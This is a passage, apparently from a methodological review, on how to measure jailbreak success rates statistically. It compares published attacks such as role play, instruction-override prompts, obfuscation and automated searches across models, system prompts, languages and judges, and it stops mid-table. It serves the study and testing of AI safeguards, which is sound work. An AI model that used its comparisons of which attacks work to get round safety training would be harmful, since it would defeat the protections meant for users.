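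Researchers also publish techniques because they work. For each of its 30 attacks, *Jailbreak Foundry* lists one main result from the original paper, nearly always on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. These success rates average 84%, and 28 of the 30 are above 50%. When Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on the same requests with the same judge, the average was 74.5% on GPT-4o, but 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Stronger safeguards explain some of the drop, but the attacks had also been selected for working on models like GPT-4o, not on the other two. This selection raises the average and, on the models the inventors used, probably makes techniques look more alike than they are, because failed techniques go unpublished.

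New techniques can differ from old ones in ways that no sample of old ones, however large, would reveal. Developers can train against public techniques, and attackers then look for others. In the *Jailbreak Foundry* tests on GPT-5.1, two techniques from late 2023 never succeeded, while two variants of a technique from October 2025 succeeded 90% and 94% of the time. A red team that had estimated σ²(t) from the 2023 techniques alone would have had no warning of these later results. Age isn't the whole explanation, since a technique from June 2025 also failed every time.

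### A taxonomy as the universe

One reply is that a test needs only a defined set of techniques, not a complete list. A tester can write down a taxonomy, draw attacks from each part of it and limit the conclusions to the techniques it covers. The MLCommons benchmark does much of this. Its taxonomy sorts attacks by mechanism into four families, eight categories and seventeen narrower mechanisms, with rules that assign each attack to exactly one narrower mechanism. Outsiders can then check which mechanisms a test covers.

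The resulting claim is narrower, because the taxonomy covers only a single text prompt from an attacker who cannot see inside the model. The benchmark excludes multi-turn conversations, images, systems that use tools, and attacks on a model's training. Maple and colleagues also take every attack from existing work, so a good score provides no direct evidence about new ones. They implemented twelve attacks and had to leave one out of the analysis. Since each attack belongs to one mechanism, the published results include no attack for at least six of the taxonomy's seventeen mechanisms.

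Attacks in the same class can have very different success rates. In JailbreakRadar, the average success rates of techniques that obscure the request range from 16% to 63%. A benchmark with one attack per mechanism therefore cannot show how much its results would change with another attack of the same type. The paper also allows a rough check of how much class matters, with twelve complete techniques in five of its six classes. Differences between classes account for 56% of the variation in the techniques' average success rates. Labels assigned at random would account for 36% on average, and with only twelve techniques the difference isn't statistically significant.

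Researchers classify techniques differently. Chu and colleagues group them by how the attacker produces the prompt, whereas Fang and colleagues classify them both by search method and by the form the request takes. Average success varied more by form, from 39.3% for rewording to 66.0% for structured formats such as code, than by search method, from 49.4% to 60.3%. A test suite balanced by search method could therefore be badly unbalanced by form, which matters more.

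A taxonomy also doesn't determine how much weight each part should get. The MLCommons taxonomy gives each mechanism's share of the evidence used to build the taxonomy. These shares could serve as weights, but they measure what people publish and submit, which may differ a good deal from what attackers use.

A universe of techniques is easiest to define within a single family, such as the 36 settings of the letter code. A tester can list all of them, so the variance between them has a clear meaning. But the result can't be generalized to other ways of attacking the model.

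### Attackers who choose

An average that counts all techniques equally describes an attacker who picks one at random. Real attackers pick what they expect to work, which makes their success rates hard to interpret. A technique can score well, for example, simply because people used it on easy tasks. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyzes a red-teaming challenge with nine tasks in which participants chose their own techniques. One task had a success rate of 48%, high enough to distort the overall comparison. The researchers found that a well-known role-play prompt was the most effective of the composite strategies, at 31.8%, only after they excluded that task.

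*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem with data from an online game run by the security company Lakera. Players try to make a language model reveal a password, and each level adds or changes a defense. For the study, the researchers randomly assigned each player one of three models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4, all now old) and one of three uses for the model (open chat, summarizing text, or talking only about wizards). They also randomized the order of the three middle levels. In about five weeks they collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players. The objective is always the same, and a player succeeds by entering the right password, so differences in the results can't come from different objectives or from a judge's errors about harm.

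The researchers assigned the defenses at random, but the players chose the attacks. The game even describes each defense to the player. Someone who faces no defense will probably just ask for the password, while someone who faces a filter will try to disguise the request. In this invented example, that is enough to reverse a comparison:

| | Weak defense | Strong defense | Raw success rate | Adjusted success rate |
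|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 72 of 90 (80%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 66% | 42.5% |
| Disguised request | 9 of 10 (90%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 37% | 60% |

The disguised request works better against both defenses, but its raw rate is lower because players used it mostly against the strong one. The adjusted rate gives the two defenses equal weight in each row, as if the researchers had told players which attack to use.

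Pfister and colleagues call their version the interventional attacker success rate. For attack type a and use s, it is

IASR(a,s) = E[Y | use = s, do(type = a)]

where Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The "do" marks an intervention. The formula asks what would happen if someone made a random attacker use type a, which is different from looking at the attackers who happened to choose it. If the defense and the use are the only things that affect both the choice and the outcome, the researchers can estimate it as

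Σ P(d | s) × P(Y = 1 | a, d, s)

summed over the defenses d, where each defense is a combination of level and model. This is the calculation in the last column of the invented table.

After adjustment, telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions succeeded much more often in the summarizing task (about 0.5) than in open chat (about 0.2). The paper prints these two figures in the opposite order, which contradicts its own wording. A plausible explanation for the difference is that a summarizer treats the player's text as material to process, so the player first has to get it treated as an instruction. In the other two uses, the model already takes the text as an instruction, and players did better with hints, indirect questions and fiction.

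The adjustment doesn't account for players' skill. Skilled players may prefer certain attack types and use them better, and only players who had passed the earlier levels reached the harder ones. The analysis also uses only the last prompt each player sent at a level. For players who passed the level, that is normally the prompt that worked, so the rates leave out their earlier failures and overstate the success rate per attempt. A classifier assigned the attack types, which can overlap. The analysis excludes the hardest level because there was too little data. The study is more useful for comparing attack types within the game than for estimating how often any of them works.

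### Instructions to the attacker

What attackers try also depends on the organizers' instructions. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions differed along thirteen dimensions, such as length and whether they define harm. They also simulated attacks using 45 sets of instructions adapted from five templates, keeping the attacking model and technique the same.

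In their regression, a one-standard-deviation shift multiplies the odds of success by 1.24 for the risk domain, 1.16 for the template and 1.31 for the target model. The template figure excludes four properties of the instructions that the regression measures separately: how detailed they are, how long they are, whether they include examples, and whether they define harm.

Those four properties explain 6.2% of the variance on the logit scale, compared with about 4% for domain, template and target model together. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. The success rate was 15.1% with definitions of harm and 18.7% without them. It was 18.0% for short instructions, 14.9% for medium ones and 19.2% for long ones.

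It is less certain which property of the instructions is responsible. Each template either includes or lacks examples, and either includes or lacks definitions, so both comparisons are between groups of five templates that also differ in many other ways. Long instructions had the highest raw success rate, but short ones did better after adjustment, which suggests that the effects of length and template are hard to separate. The main patterns reappeared when a proprietary frontier model replaced the attacker and when it served as the target. Two teams that use the same technique on the same model could therefore report noticeably different success rates because only one of them gave its attacker examples.

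## How much depends on the model and on its pairings

The model accounted for roughly a third to two-fifths of the variation in the grid of eight techniques (under the Qwen3 judge), among the twelve complete techniques in JailbreakRadar, and in the grid of harm categories. These shares depend heavily on which models the researchers chose.

### Capability and safety training

Part of the difference between models is related to their general ability. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. The researchers removed the safety training from 22 open-weight models so that they would agree to act as attackers. The 29 targets came mostly from older open-weight families (Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5), but included some closed models such as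 o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The attackers used refinement, tree search, persuasion and a conversation that escalates over several turns. They had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 requests from HarmBench. The paper's first version, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (May 2025), covered more than 500 pairings.

The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, on which the strongest attacker scored about 62%. As the targets' scores approached that level, the highest success rate against them declined gradually. Beyond it, success fell steeply. For each target, the researchers fitted the line

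logit(ASR) = b + k × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)]

using the best technique for each pairing. The median line has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. With these values, an attacker that scores 62% succeeds on about 31% of requests against an equally capable target. It succeeds on 71% against a target that scores 38%, and on 7% against one that scores 82%.

In this equation, the attacker and the target make separate contributions, even though the rule is about the gap between them. If k were the same for every target, the two would interact only on the probability scale, not on the logit scale. The first version of the study, with two techniques, found that a stronger technique shifted the curve but hardly changed its slope. The later version, with four techniques, found that stronger techniques also make the curve steeper, so their advantage depends on the capability gap even on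 the logit scale.

Capability does not fully explain jailbreak success. The three Llama 2 models and Llama 3-8B resisted far more capable attackers, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to unusually heavy safety training. Later Llama releases followed the general trend. More capable models are also usually newer, and their developers may have put more work into safety. Because developers rarely disclose how much safety training they do, the study cannot separate the effect of safety training from that of capability.

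These results suggest that if a test always uses the same attacker, success rates will all approach zero as new models surpass that attacker, even if a stronger one would find large differences between the models. Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human red teams will lose effectiveness in the same way. Their forecast assumes that current techniques will remain representative, which seems doubtful because some newer techniques did much better than older ones on GPT-5.1 in the *Jailbreak Foundry* tests.

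### Models from one developer

Two models from the same developer tend to resemble each other, presumably because developers reuse training data, safety policies and methods. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, tested two releases from each of four developers. They used the 363 prompt pairs from *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, each with an image version and a text-only version. Human raters gave 82,256 harm ratings.

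| Family | Earlier release | ASR | Later release | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4o | 19% | GPT-5 | 27% |
| Claude | Sonnet 3.5 | 9% | Sonnet 4.5 | 19% |
| Pixtral | 12B | 62% | Large | 55% |
| Qwen | VL Plus | 39% | Omni | 34% |

The four families rank in the same order in both generations. In an analysis of variance on these eight rates, the estimated variance is 0.036 between developers and 0.003 between releases from the same developer. The developer therefore accounts for about 92% of the total variance, although the 95% interval is wide (43% to 99%) because there are only four developers.

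Averaging over eight such models, two from each of four developers, is about as precise as averaging over four independent models. The variance of the average is 0.036/4 + 0.003/8, or 0.0094, compared with 0.039/8, or 0.0049, if all eight were independent.

The ranking of the model families is better established than the changes in their vulnerability over time. Ford and colleagues report that GPT became more vulnerable by 8 points and Claude by 10. *Same Model, Different Weakness* used the same prompts and later models, but kept only nine of the twelve English-speaking raters, to match a Spanish-speaking panel. Its English rates are 18.1% for GPT-5 and 11.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, close to those of their predecessors. The apparent decline in safety may therefore come largely from the three excluded raters.

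The choice of model seems to matter no more than the choice of prompt, and perhaps only half as much, even among models as different as Claude and Pixtral. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, the variance on the logit scale is about 1.4 between the four models and 3.0 between prompts. In Ford and colleagues' regression, which did not fully converge, the variance between the eight models is about 2.3 for prompts with images and 1.4 for text-only prompts, compared with 2.3 between prompts.

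When the technique is the object of measurement, a tester has to decide whether the models are a fixed facet. A company that wants to know which techniques threaten its own three products should treat them as fixed. A paper that claims its technique is stronger in general should treat models as random. The error from sampling models then has two parts:

σ²(dt)/n_d + σ²(mt:d)/n_m

Here σ²(dt) measures how much a technique's relative strength varies between developers, and σ²(mt:d) measures how much it varies between models from one developer. The test covers n_d developers and n_m models in all. Adding another Llama model to a set that already includes one increases n_m but not n_d, so it reduces only the second part.

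There are so few frontier models that a tester can sometimes include nearly all of them. It is then natural to treat them as fixed, but the result applies only to those models, not to their successors.

### Changed gaps and reversed rankings

An interaction between model and technique can change the gap between two models without reversing their ranking. Suppose model A is 40 points more vulnerable than model B to role play and equally vulnerable to translation. The gap changes by 40 points between techniques, but A is never the safer model. If A is instead 20 points more vulnerable to role play and 20 points less vulnerable to translation, the interaction is just as large, but which model is safer now depends on the technique. Reversals become likely when the interaction is large relative to the models' average difference.

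*Same Model, Different Weakness* contains both kinds. The study tested 363 attack scenarios in their original language and in Mexican Spanish translation, each with and without an image. Nine native speakers of each language rated the responses.

| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% |

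By the mean-square method, the model accounts for 78% of the variance in these eight rates and the language for less than 1%. The remaining 21% is mostly their interaction. Language therefore made almost no consistent difference, but it did change which model was most vulnerable.

The gap between Pixtral and Qwen clearly changed, from 19 points in one direction to about 4 in the other, but the reversal is less certain. Each model gave 726 responses in each language, so chance alone could move the difference between two rates by up to about five points. The researchers' regression supports a real difference in Spanish, but it counts nine ratings of one response as nine separate pieces of evidence about the model.

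The same caution applies to the three-way interaction of model, language and image. In Spanish, GPT-5 was more vulnerable than Claude to prompts with images (12.0% vs. 10.5%) but less vulnerable to text-only prompts (10.5% vs. 12.3%). Both differences also count as real in the regression, although each rate comes from only 363 responses.

Language mostly changed the size of the gaps between techniques. The odds of success were lower in Spanish for all five techniques that the study compares across languages, and the odds for role play fell the most, by 55%. Role play was still the strongest of the study's named techniques, and telling the model to ignore its instructions was still the weakest. Prompts that relied on a harmful image had 58% higher odds of success in Spanish. The researchers infer that safety training fails in different ways for language and for images. But different people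 rated the two languages, and the Spanish-speaking panel may have judged responses to such images more severely.

### The same attack under another system prompt

A model's standing instructions, or system prompt, can also change which attacks work. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed only the system prompt. They tested seven older open-weight models in a default state and with five personality descriptions, one for each of the "Big Five" traits in psychology. The attacks were refinement, a genetic search, and a search guided by the probabilities that the model assigns to its next words. The researchers prepared each attack on 50 requests in the default state, then reused the text with each personality description.

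The largest change was on Llama 2-7B, where a description of a conscientious personality raised the success rate of the probability-guided search from 2% to 58%. The same description changed the rates of the other two techniques there by at most two percentage points. With the probability-guided search, it made no difference on Llama 2-13B and lowered the rate on Llama 3-8B by 12 percentage points. Park and colleagues conclude that no trait is safe or unsafe in itself.

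The paper publishes all 126 success rates (seven models, three techniques and six states), so the mean-square method can split them:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Technique | 45% |
| Model | 23% |
| Model and technique together | 27% |
| State, alone or paired with model or technique | 1% |
| Remainder (three-way interaction and chance) | 4% |

The state hardly matters on average. The success rate varied by more than 30 points across states in only four of the 21 pairings of model and technique, all with Llama models, and by 16 points or less in the other 17. Some pairings had little room to change because the search already succeeded more than 90% of the time on Mistral, Vicuna and Qwen2.5. The shares for technique are imprecise because there are only three techniques.

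Park and colleagues emphasize that in 18 of the 21 pairings, at least one personality gave a higher success rate than the default. Chance alone would produce about 17 or 18 such pairings, because if the six states were interchangeable, the default would have the highest rate in one pairing out of six.

There is better evidence that some of the individual effects are real. The researchers tried ten paraphrases of each trait description on Llama 2-13B, using the probability-guided search. The trait described accounted for 73.5% of the variance in success rates between paraphrases. Wording still mattered. The original description of an agreeable personality lowered the rate from 14% to 6%, while its paraphrases averaged 18.4%.

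The effects do not seem to carry over even between two sizes of the same model. The researchers also tried 15 role prompts that users had shared online, such as instructions to act as a data analyst. All 15 raised the search's success rate on Llama 2-7B, from 2% to between 10% and 86%. But the correlation between the rates on Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-13B is about −0.1, so the success rate with a role on one model did not help predict the rate on the other.

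The interaction between model and technique is much larger, at 27% of the variance. That is less than the 42% remainder in the grid of eight techniques, though the two grids share only one model and use different judges. Even so, the interaction rarely reverses the order of two models by a wide margin. When results are averaged over the states and each pair of models is compared under each pair of techniques, the order reverses in 16 of 63 comparisons, and both gaps are at least ten points in only three. In one of those three, the probability-guided search succeeded 24% of the time on Llama 2-7B and 79% on Llama 3-8B, while the genetic search succeeded 17% of the time on Llama 2-7B and never on Llama 3-8B.

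### Universal and transferable techniques

If most techniques were universal, meaning that they work across objectives, the technique-by-objective component σ²(to) would be small. The model-by-technique component σ²(mt) would likewise be small if most techniques were transferable, meaning that they work across models. Small components don't show that techniques are universal or transferable, because techniques that fail everywhere also keep both components small. A single universal technique among ordinary ones can increase σ²(to), because it removes differences between objectives that remain under the other techniques.

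"Transfer" can also refer to either a prompt or a procedure. A prompt transfers if the same text works on another model, while a procedure transfers if rerunning it on the new model works, though it may produce a different prompt. Park and colleagues tested prompt transfer across system prompts. The attacks they had prepared in the default state succeeded 37.8% of the time there and 38.2% of the time under the five personalities, so on average the prompts lost no effectiveness.

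Their results across models concern the second kind, because they ran each procedure separately on every model. Averaged over the states, the probability-guided search succeeded between 70% and 97% of the time on five models, but only 24% and 19% of the time on the two Llama 2 models. Although its success rate did not transfer to Llama 2, it was still the strongest of the three techniques on all seven models. A tester who used only the default state would have missed this, because the search was the weakest technique on Llama 2-7B in that state.

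Other studies found that the ranking of techniques does change with the target. In Panfilov and colleagues' experiments, refinement and tree search did better overall, but persuasion and multi-turn escalation did better on the more robust targets. Researchers who compare techniques on weak models, where attacks often succeed, could therefore pick the wrong techniques for testing a well-defended model.

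Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, compared far more techniques, applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. This gave 10,800 attempts, presumably including the 300 requests in their original form, which they tested on five small open-weight models. The median method succeeded between 2% and 26% of the time, depending on the model. The best method on Llama 3.2-3B succeeded 14% of the time, and the best on Ministral-8B succeeded more than 90% of the time. Four different methods ranked first across the five models.

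The experiment tested every method with every request on every model, so its outcomes should be enough to estimate all seven variance components. Kirch and colleagues instead used them to study whether successful jailbreaks look alike inside a model. They trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity at the end of a prompt to predict whether the attempt will succeed. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On methods that had appeared in the training data, the probes were right at least 70% of the time, and more than 80% of the time on three of the models.

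The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn and tested the probes on it. Accuracy was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing, except on Ministral-8B. They conclude that different methods exploit different features of a prompt, so a defense built around one common sign of a jailbreak would miss many attacks.

Part of the drop may have a simpler explanation. If one method succeeds much more often than another, a probe can score well by detecting which method was used, without detecting anything that successful prompts have in common. It would then fail on a method that was not in its training data. Measuring accuracy within each method it was trained on would help distinguish these explanations.

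Signs of success carried over better between system prompts, in a test with one model and one technique. Park and colleagues trained a probe on attempts against Llama 2-13B under the personality descriptions and tested it under the role prompts. It scored 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.98 on new examples under the personality descriptions. However, the same 50 requests recur in every state, so the probe may have partly learned which requests are easy.

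None of these experiments directly measures how universal the techniques are. The closest evidence is still the comparison of two techniques on Vicuna, where the objectives' success probabilities had a correlation of roughly 0.5.

### Do the interactions have a simple structure?

An interaction has a simple structure if a few traits of each model can explain it. With one trait, it would take the form

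ν(mt) ≈ a(m) × b(t)

For example, a(m) could be how readily model m accepts a fictional setting, and b(t) how much technique t relies on one. A red team could then estimate a(m) for a new model from a few tests and use old results to predict its other weaknesses. No published study appears to have tested this on a large grid of jailbreak techniques and models, but two studies of related data give some indication.

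Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used item response theory to estimate the abilities of 134 models on each of eight safety benchmarks. They then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying traits, or factors, that could reproduce the correlations between these abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance between the models' abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. If the eight abilities were unrelated, any three of them would account for 37.5%.

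The researchers call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations of about −0.7. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. A single safety score would therefore hide important differences, but three would preserve most of what the eight benchmarks measure.

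This is encouraging for reusing old results. Three 25-question tests, selected using other models, ranked new models on the three abilities much as the full benchmarks did, with correlations of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89. But these results compare benchmarks rather than jailbreak techniques, and most of the eight benchmarks use plain requests. One of them, the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, tests whether a change of style gets harmful requests answered. It was grouped under refusal strictness with two other benchmarks of harmful requests, so models that refuse plain requests may also tend to resist this kind of disguise. This is weak evidence about techniques that work in other ways.

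Models with similar abilities can also fail on different requests. Of the 8,911 pairs of models, 41 were too similar to tell apart with a 40-question test on any benchmark, and 24 of these were from the same developer. Yet the two models within these pairs scored differently on a median of 1,052 questions, about a fifth of the total. Some of these differences are noise, because a model doesn't always repeat its answers. The rest come from an interaction between model and objective that the eight ability scores do not capture.

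In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) tried to predict a new model's jailbreak success rate from models they had already tested. They collected responses from 82 models to 2,622 prompts and used 79 of the models for prediction. Their method turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its content, measures how far apart two models' responses are on average, and places similar models close together on a map. It then predicts the new model's success rate by combining the rates of its neighbors on the map with its own rate on the few prompts it has answered.

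With 50 prompts, about 98% fewer than the full set, the method was good at finding the most vulnerable quarter of the models. It scored 0.94 on a measure that combines the share of those models it found with the share of its flagged models that were in that quarter. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would give about 0.25.

But most of this saving comes from using fewer prompts, not from the old results. With 50 prompts, the combination gave the new model's own success rate 84% of the weight, and adding the old results reduced the average error by only about 0.3 percentage points. With five prompts, adding them reduced it by about 5 points. Fifty prompts are enough for this purpose because the standard error of the resulting rate is at most 7 points, which is small compared with the difference between a weak model and a strong one.

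The predictions also concern only a model's main effect, which is its average success rate. Helm and colleagues got some evidence about pairings from a second experiment, in which they transferred defenses between models. For each of 23 models, they chose the example refusal that protected it best when placed before every prompt, then tried these examples on other models. With a keyword rule as the judge, an example chosen for another model from the same developer worked no better than one chosen for a random model. An example chosen for the nearest model on the map reduced the success rate by 4.1 points more than one from the same developer. With a language model as the judge, this difference was only 0.9 points.

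Ford and colleagues' data show a similar pattern across generations. The overall success rates of the earlier and later releases have a correlation of 0.98, so a family's average was a good guide to that of its next model. The effect of adding an image was much less consistent, with a correlation of about 0.04 between earlier and later releases across the four families. The success rate of text-only prompts was 21 points higher than that of prompts with images on GPT-4o, but one point lower on GPT-5. Prompts with images were more successful on both Qwen models, but the difference shrank from 16 points to 2. Text-only prompts were more successful on both Pixtral models, and the difference grew from 2 points to 10. (These figures come from the paper's full table of success rates, which disagrees with some of the numbers in its text.) Four families are too few for a firm conclusion, but both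 studies suggest that a developer's models share a general level of safety more than particular weaknesses.

Predicting results for a new model is probably harder than these studies imply. Helm et al. and Fonseca Rivera et al. both tested their methods on models set aside at random, so a test model often had close relatives among the models used for prediction. The first model of a new generation has no relatives from that generation to predict from. A fairer test would use only models released before a certain date to predict those released afterwards.

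Even results for the same model may not apply once its instructions change. Helm and colleagues ran Gemma 3-4B, a small open-weight model, with 100 different system prompts, and the jailbreak success rate under the keyword rule ranged from 22% to 80%. Fifty attack prompts were again enough to identify most of the vulnerable versions, though less reliably than across different models. For a new release, or an old one with new instructions, a red team can make a first estimate of the overall success rate from old results and correct it with a few dozen prompts. The team would still have to run each technique to find out which ones the model is weak to.

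## Repeated attempts and errors in judging

If a red team tries each combination of technique, objective and model only once, the last of the seven variance components includes both the three-way interaction and random variation. Attacks often make random choices when building a prompt, the model can respond differently to the same prompt, and a language-model judge may give different verdicts on the same response.

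### Separating the sources of chance

Measuring each source requires a different kind of repetition. Rerunning the attack changes the prompt, the response and the verdict. Sending the same prompt again changes only the response and the verdict, and judging the same response again changes only the verdict. The more two outcomes have in common, the higher their covariance (how strongly they vary together), so an analyst can find each component by subtraction. The table applies this method to the last component of the earlier invented test, which was 0.110. The other six components add up to 0.100.

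| What the two outcomes share | Invented covariance | Source of the increase | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, technique and objective | 0.130 | Three-way interaction (0.130 − 0.100) | 0.030 |
| The prompt as well | 0.160 | Randomness in the attack | 0.030 |
| The response as well | 0.200 | Randomness in the response | 0.040 |
| The verdict as well (the total variance) | 0.210 | Randomness in the judge | 0.010 |

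Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always remove the randomness in responses. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent each of 20 harmless prompts ten times to two Claude models at temperature zero. The answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

Repetition with the same judge cannot reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time.

### Do published attacks succeed consistently?

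Monteuuis and colleagues also tested refinement, tree search, multi-turn escalation and repeated sampling with small random changes to the text. They targeted five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and used two sizes of Llama Guard, a model trained to classify harmful content, as judges. An attack counted as consistent only if the judge returned "harmful" every time. Requiring ten "harmful" verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 configurations; for refinement, it fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

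The judge's randomness caused all of this decline. With the judge's temperature at zero, the success rate was the same for one verdict as for ten. Raising the judge's temperature to 1.0 lowered the success rate for ten verdicts by 15 to 54 points, in one case from 86% to 32%. Changing the target model's temperature moved the rate by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction.

The ten verdicts probably all concerned the same response, because the rate did not fall at all when the judge's temperature was zero, and new responses would have varied. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the judges than about whether an attack works a second time. By contrast, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* found that repeated gradings agreed more closely than repeated attacks, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.62. But it used the majority of five verdicts, which removes much of the judge's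 randomness.

Requiring ten verdicts out of ten also changes what the test measures. A judge that recognizes a harmful response 95% of the time would recognize it ten times in a row only about 60% of the time. Averaging the ten verdicts would reduce the noise without this drop. The experiment's size is also unclear, because the paper mentions a ten-prompt evaluation set but calculates its confidence intervals for 1,000 prompts.

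### Counting any success in K attempts

Many jailbreak papers use a more lenient rule and count an objective as a success if any of K attempts works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K

An objective with a 1% chance per attempt then has a 98% chance of counting as a success after 392 attempts. The rule also changes how much objectives seem to differ:

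| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard objective: 1% | 1% | 18% | 98% |
| Easy objective: 10% | 10% | 88% | 100% |
| Gap | 9 points | 70 points | 2 points |

The variance between objectives first grows and then almost disappears, although nothing about the objectives, the technique or the model has changed.

Differences between techniques can shrink in the same way once every technique has enough attempts. Unequal numbers of attempts can also create a difference between equally effective techniques. If two techniques each succeed 5% of the time per attempt, one given a single attempt would score 5% and one given 25 would score 72%. In the grid of eight techniques, the nested story was limited to one response and rewriting to 25.

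Even when every technique gets the same K, the ranking can change with K, because repetition helps a technique less the more its success depends on the objective. Suppose technique X has a 10% chance of success per attempt on every objective, while technique Y always succeeds on a tenth of the objectives and never on the rest. Both score 10% with one attempt, but with 20 attempts X scores 88% and Y still scores 10%.

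*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind on GPT-4.1-mini. Randomly changing the letters of a request succeeded less often on the first attempt than adding suffixes from a trained generator, but more often by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of 159 requests and the generated suffixes on 75%. On Llama 3.1-8B, a close relative of the model used to train the generator, the suffixes did slightly better, at 100% to 98%. The number of attempts can therefore affect the interaction between model and technique as well as the main effects.

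Feng and colleagues describe the spread of success probabilities across objectives with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. For large K, the share of objectives with at least one success is then approximately

1 − [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × K^(−a)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. If many objectives have almost no chance per attempt, a is small and the rate rises slowly. Using 100 attempts per objective, the researchers predicted the rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 points. Applying 1 − (1 − p)^K to each objective's observed rate gave an average error of 12 points, partly because it assumes that an objective with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed.

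### Comparing rates that measure different things

Chouldechova and colleagues require an ASR to specify a success criterion s, a distribution D of harmful requests, and conditions C on the attacker. They call these three together a probabilistic threat model. For a single attempt, the true success probability α is the probability that the response to a request drawn from D meets s. An actual test uses a judge in place of s and a list of requests in place of D.

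Two attack success rates (ASRs) are comparable if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence) and if the judge and the list of requests measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity). Changing the number of attempts changes the quantity being estimated, so ASRs based on different numbers of attempts may not be meaningful to compare, even with a perfect judge.

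Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates on Llama 2-13B of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for an automated character search. Huang and colleagues' method sampled eight responses at each of 49 settings for randomness in word choice, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The character search ran for 500 steps, but the researchers judged only one response, to the final prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have tried 392 of the 500 intermediate prompts and counted the search as successful if any of them worked.

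They then tested whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable. For each of 100 requests, they collected 49 responses under every setting and tried higher temperatures. The success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed but gave a small chance to others that had almost never succeeded. These changes roughly offset each other in the single-response rate, but the small chances added up over 49 attempts.

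Repeated sampling can make plain requests look like a strong jailbreak. JailbreakRadar compared techniques given about 50 tries against plain questions given one. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent JailbreakRadar's 160 questions, unchanged, to Llama 2-7B 50 times each at temperature 2.0, 83% of the questions got at least one successful response. In JailbreakRadar, the strongest of the 17 techniques had scored 88% on this model, and most had scored below 60%.

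The 83% and 88% come from different judges, and a temperature of 2.0 is unusually high, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of extra attempts. It does show that a technique given 50 tries needs to be compared with plain requests that also get 50 tries. Nguyen and colleagues repeated plain requests a hundred times at an ordinary temperature, and their results support the same conclusion.

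### "Harmful" requests that were harmless

A list of requests can also fail to represent the harm it is meant to test. Chouldechova and colleagues checked JailbreakRadar's ten questions on political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. One question clearly asked for something the policy prohibited, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Many asked whether the model could help with a task, such as lobbying, but didn't include enough detail for it to do so. JailbreakRadar's adult-content category included a question about using dating apps successfully.

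JailbreakRadar reported jailbreak success rates above 80% for political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading, because complying with most of the questions in this category would not clearly break OpenAI's rules. Deciding which borderline cases count as violations requires judgment, and the team reviewed only this category in detail.

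Harmless questions act as easy objectives, so they inflate the variance between objectives. They may also help explain why three of JailbreakRadar's techniques did worse than asking the questions directly, since disguising a question that the model would have answered anyway can only lower the success rate.

### How judge errors change a success rate

Suppose a share α of responses are true successes. The judge correctly marks some of these as successes, and that proportion is its true positive rate (TPR). It also wrongly marks some of the remaining 1 − α, and that proportion is its false positive rate (FPR). The expected ASR is the sum of the two groups:

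expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe models and a judge that is equally accurate on both. The error rates in the table follow from their figures.

| | True success rate | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
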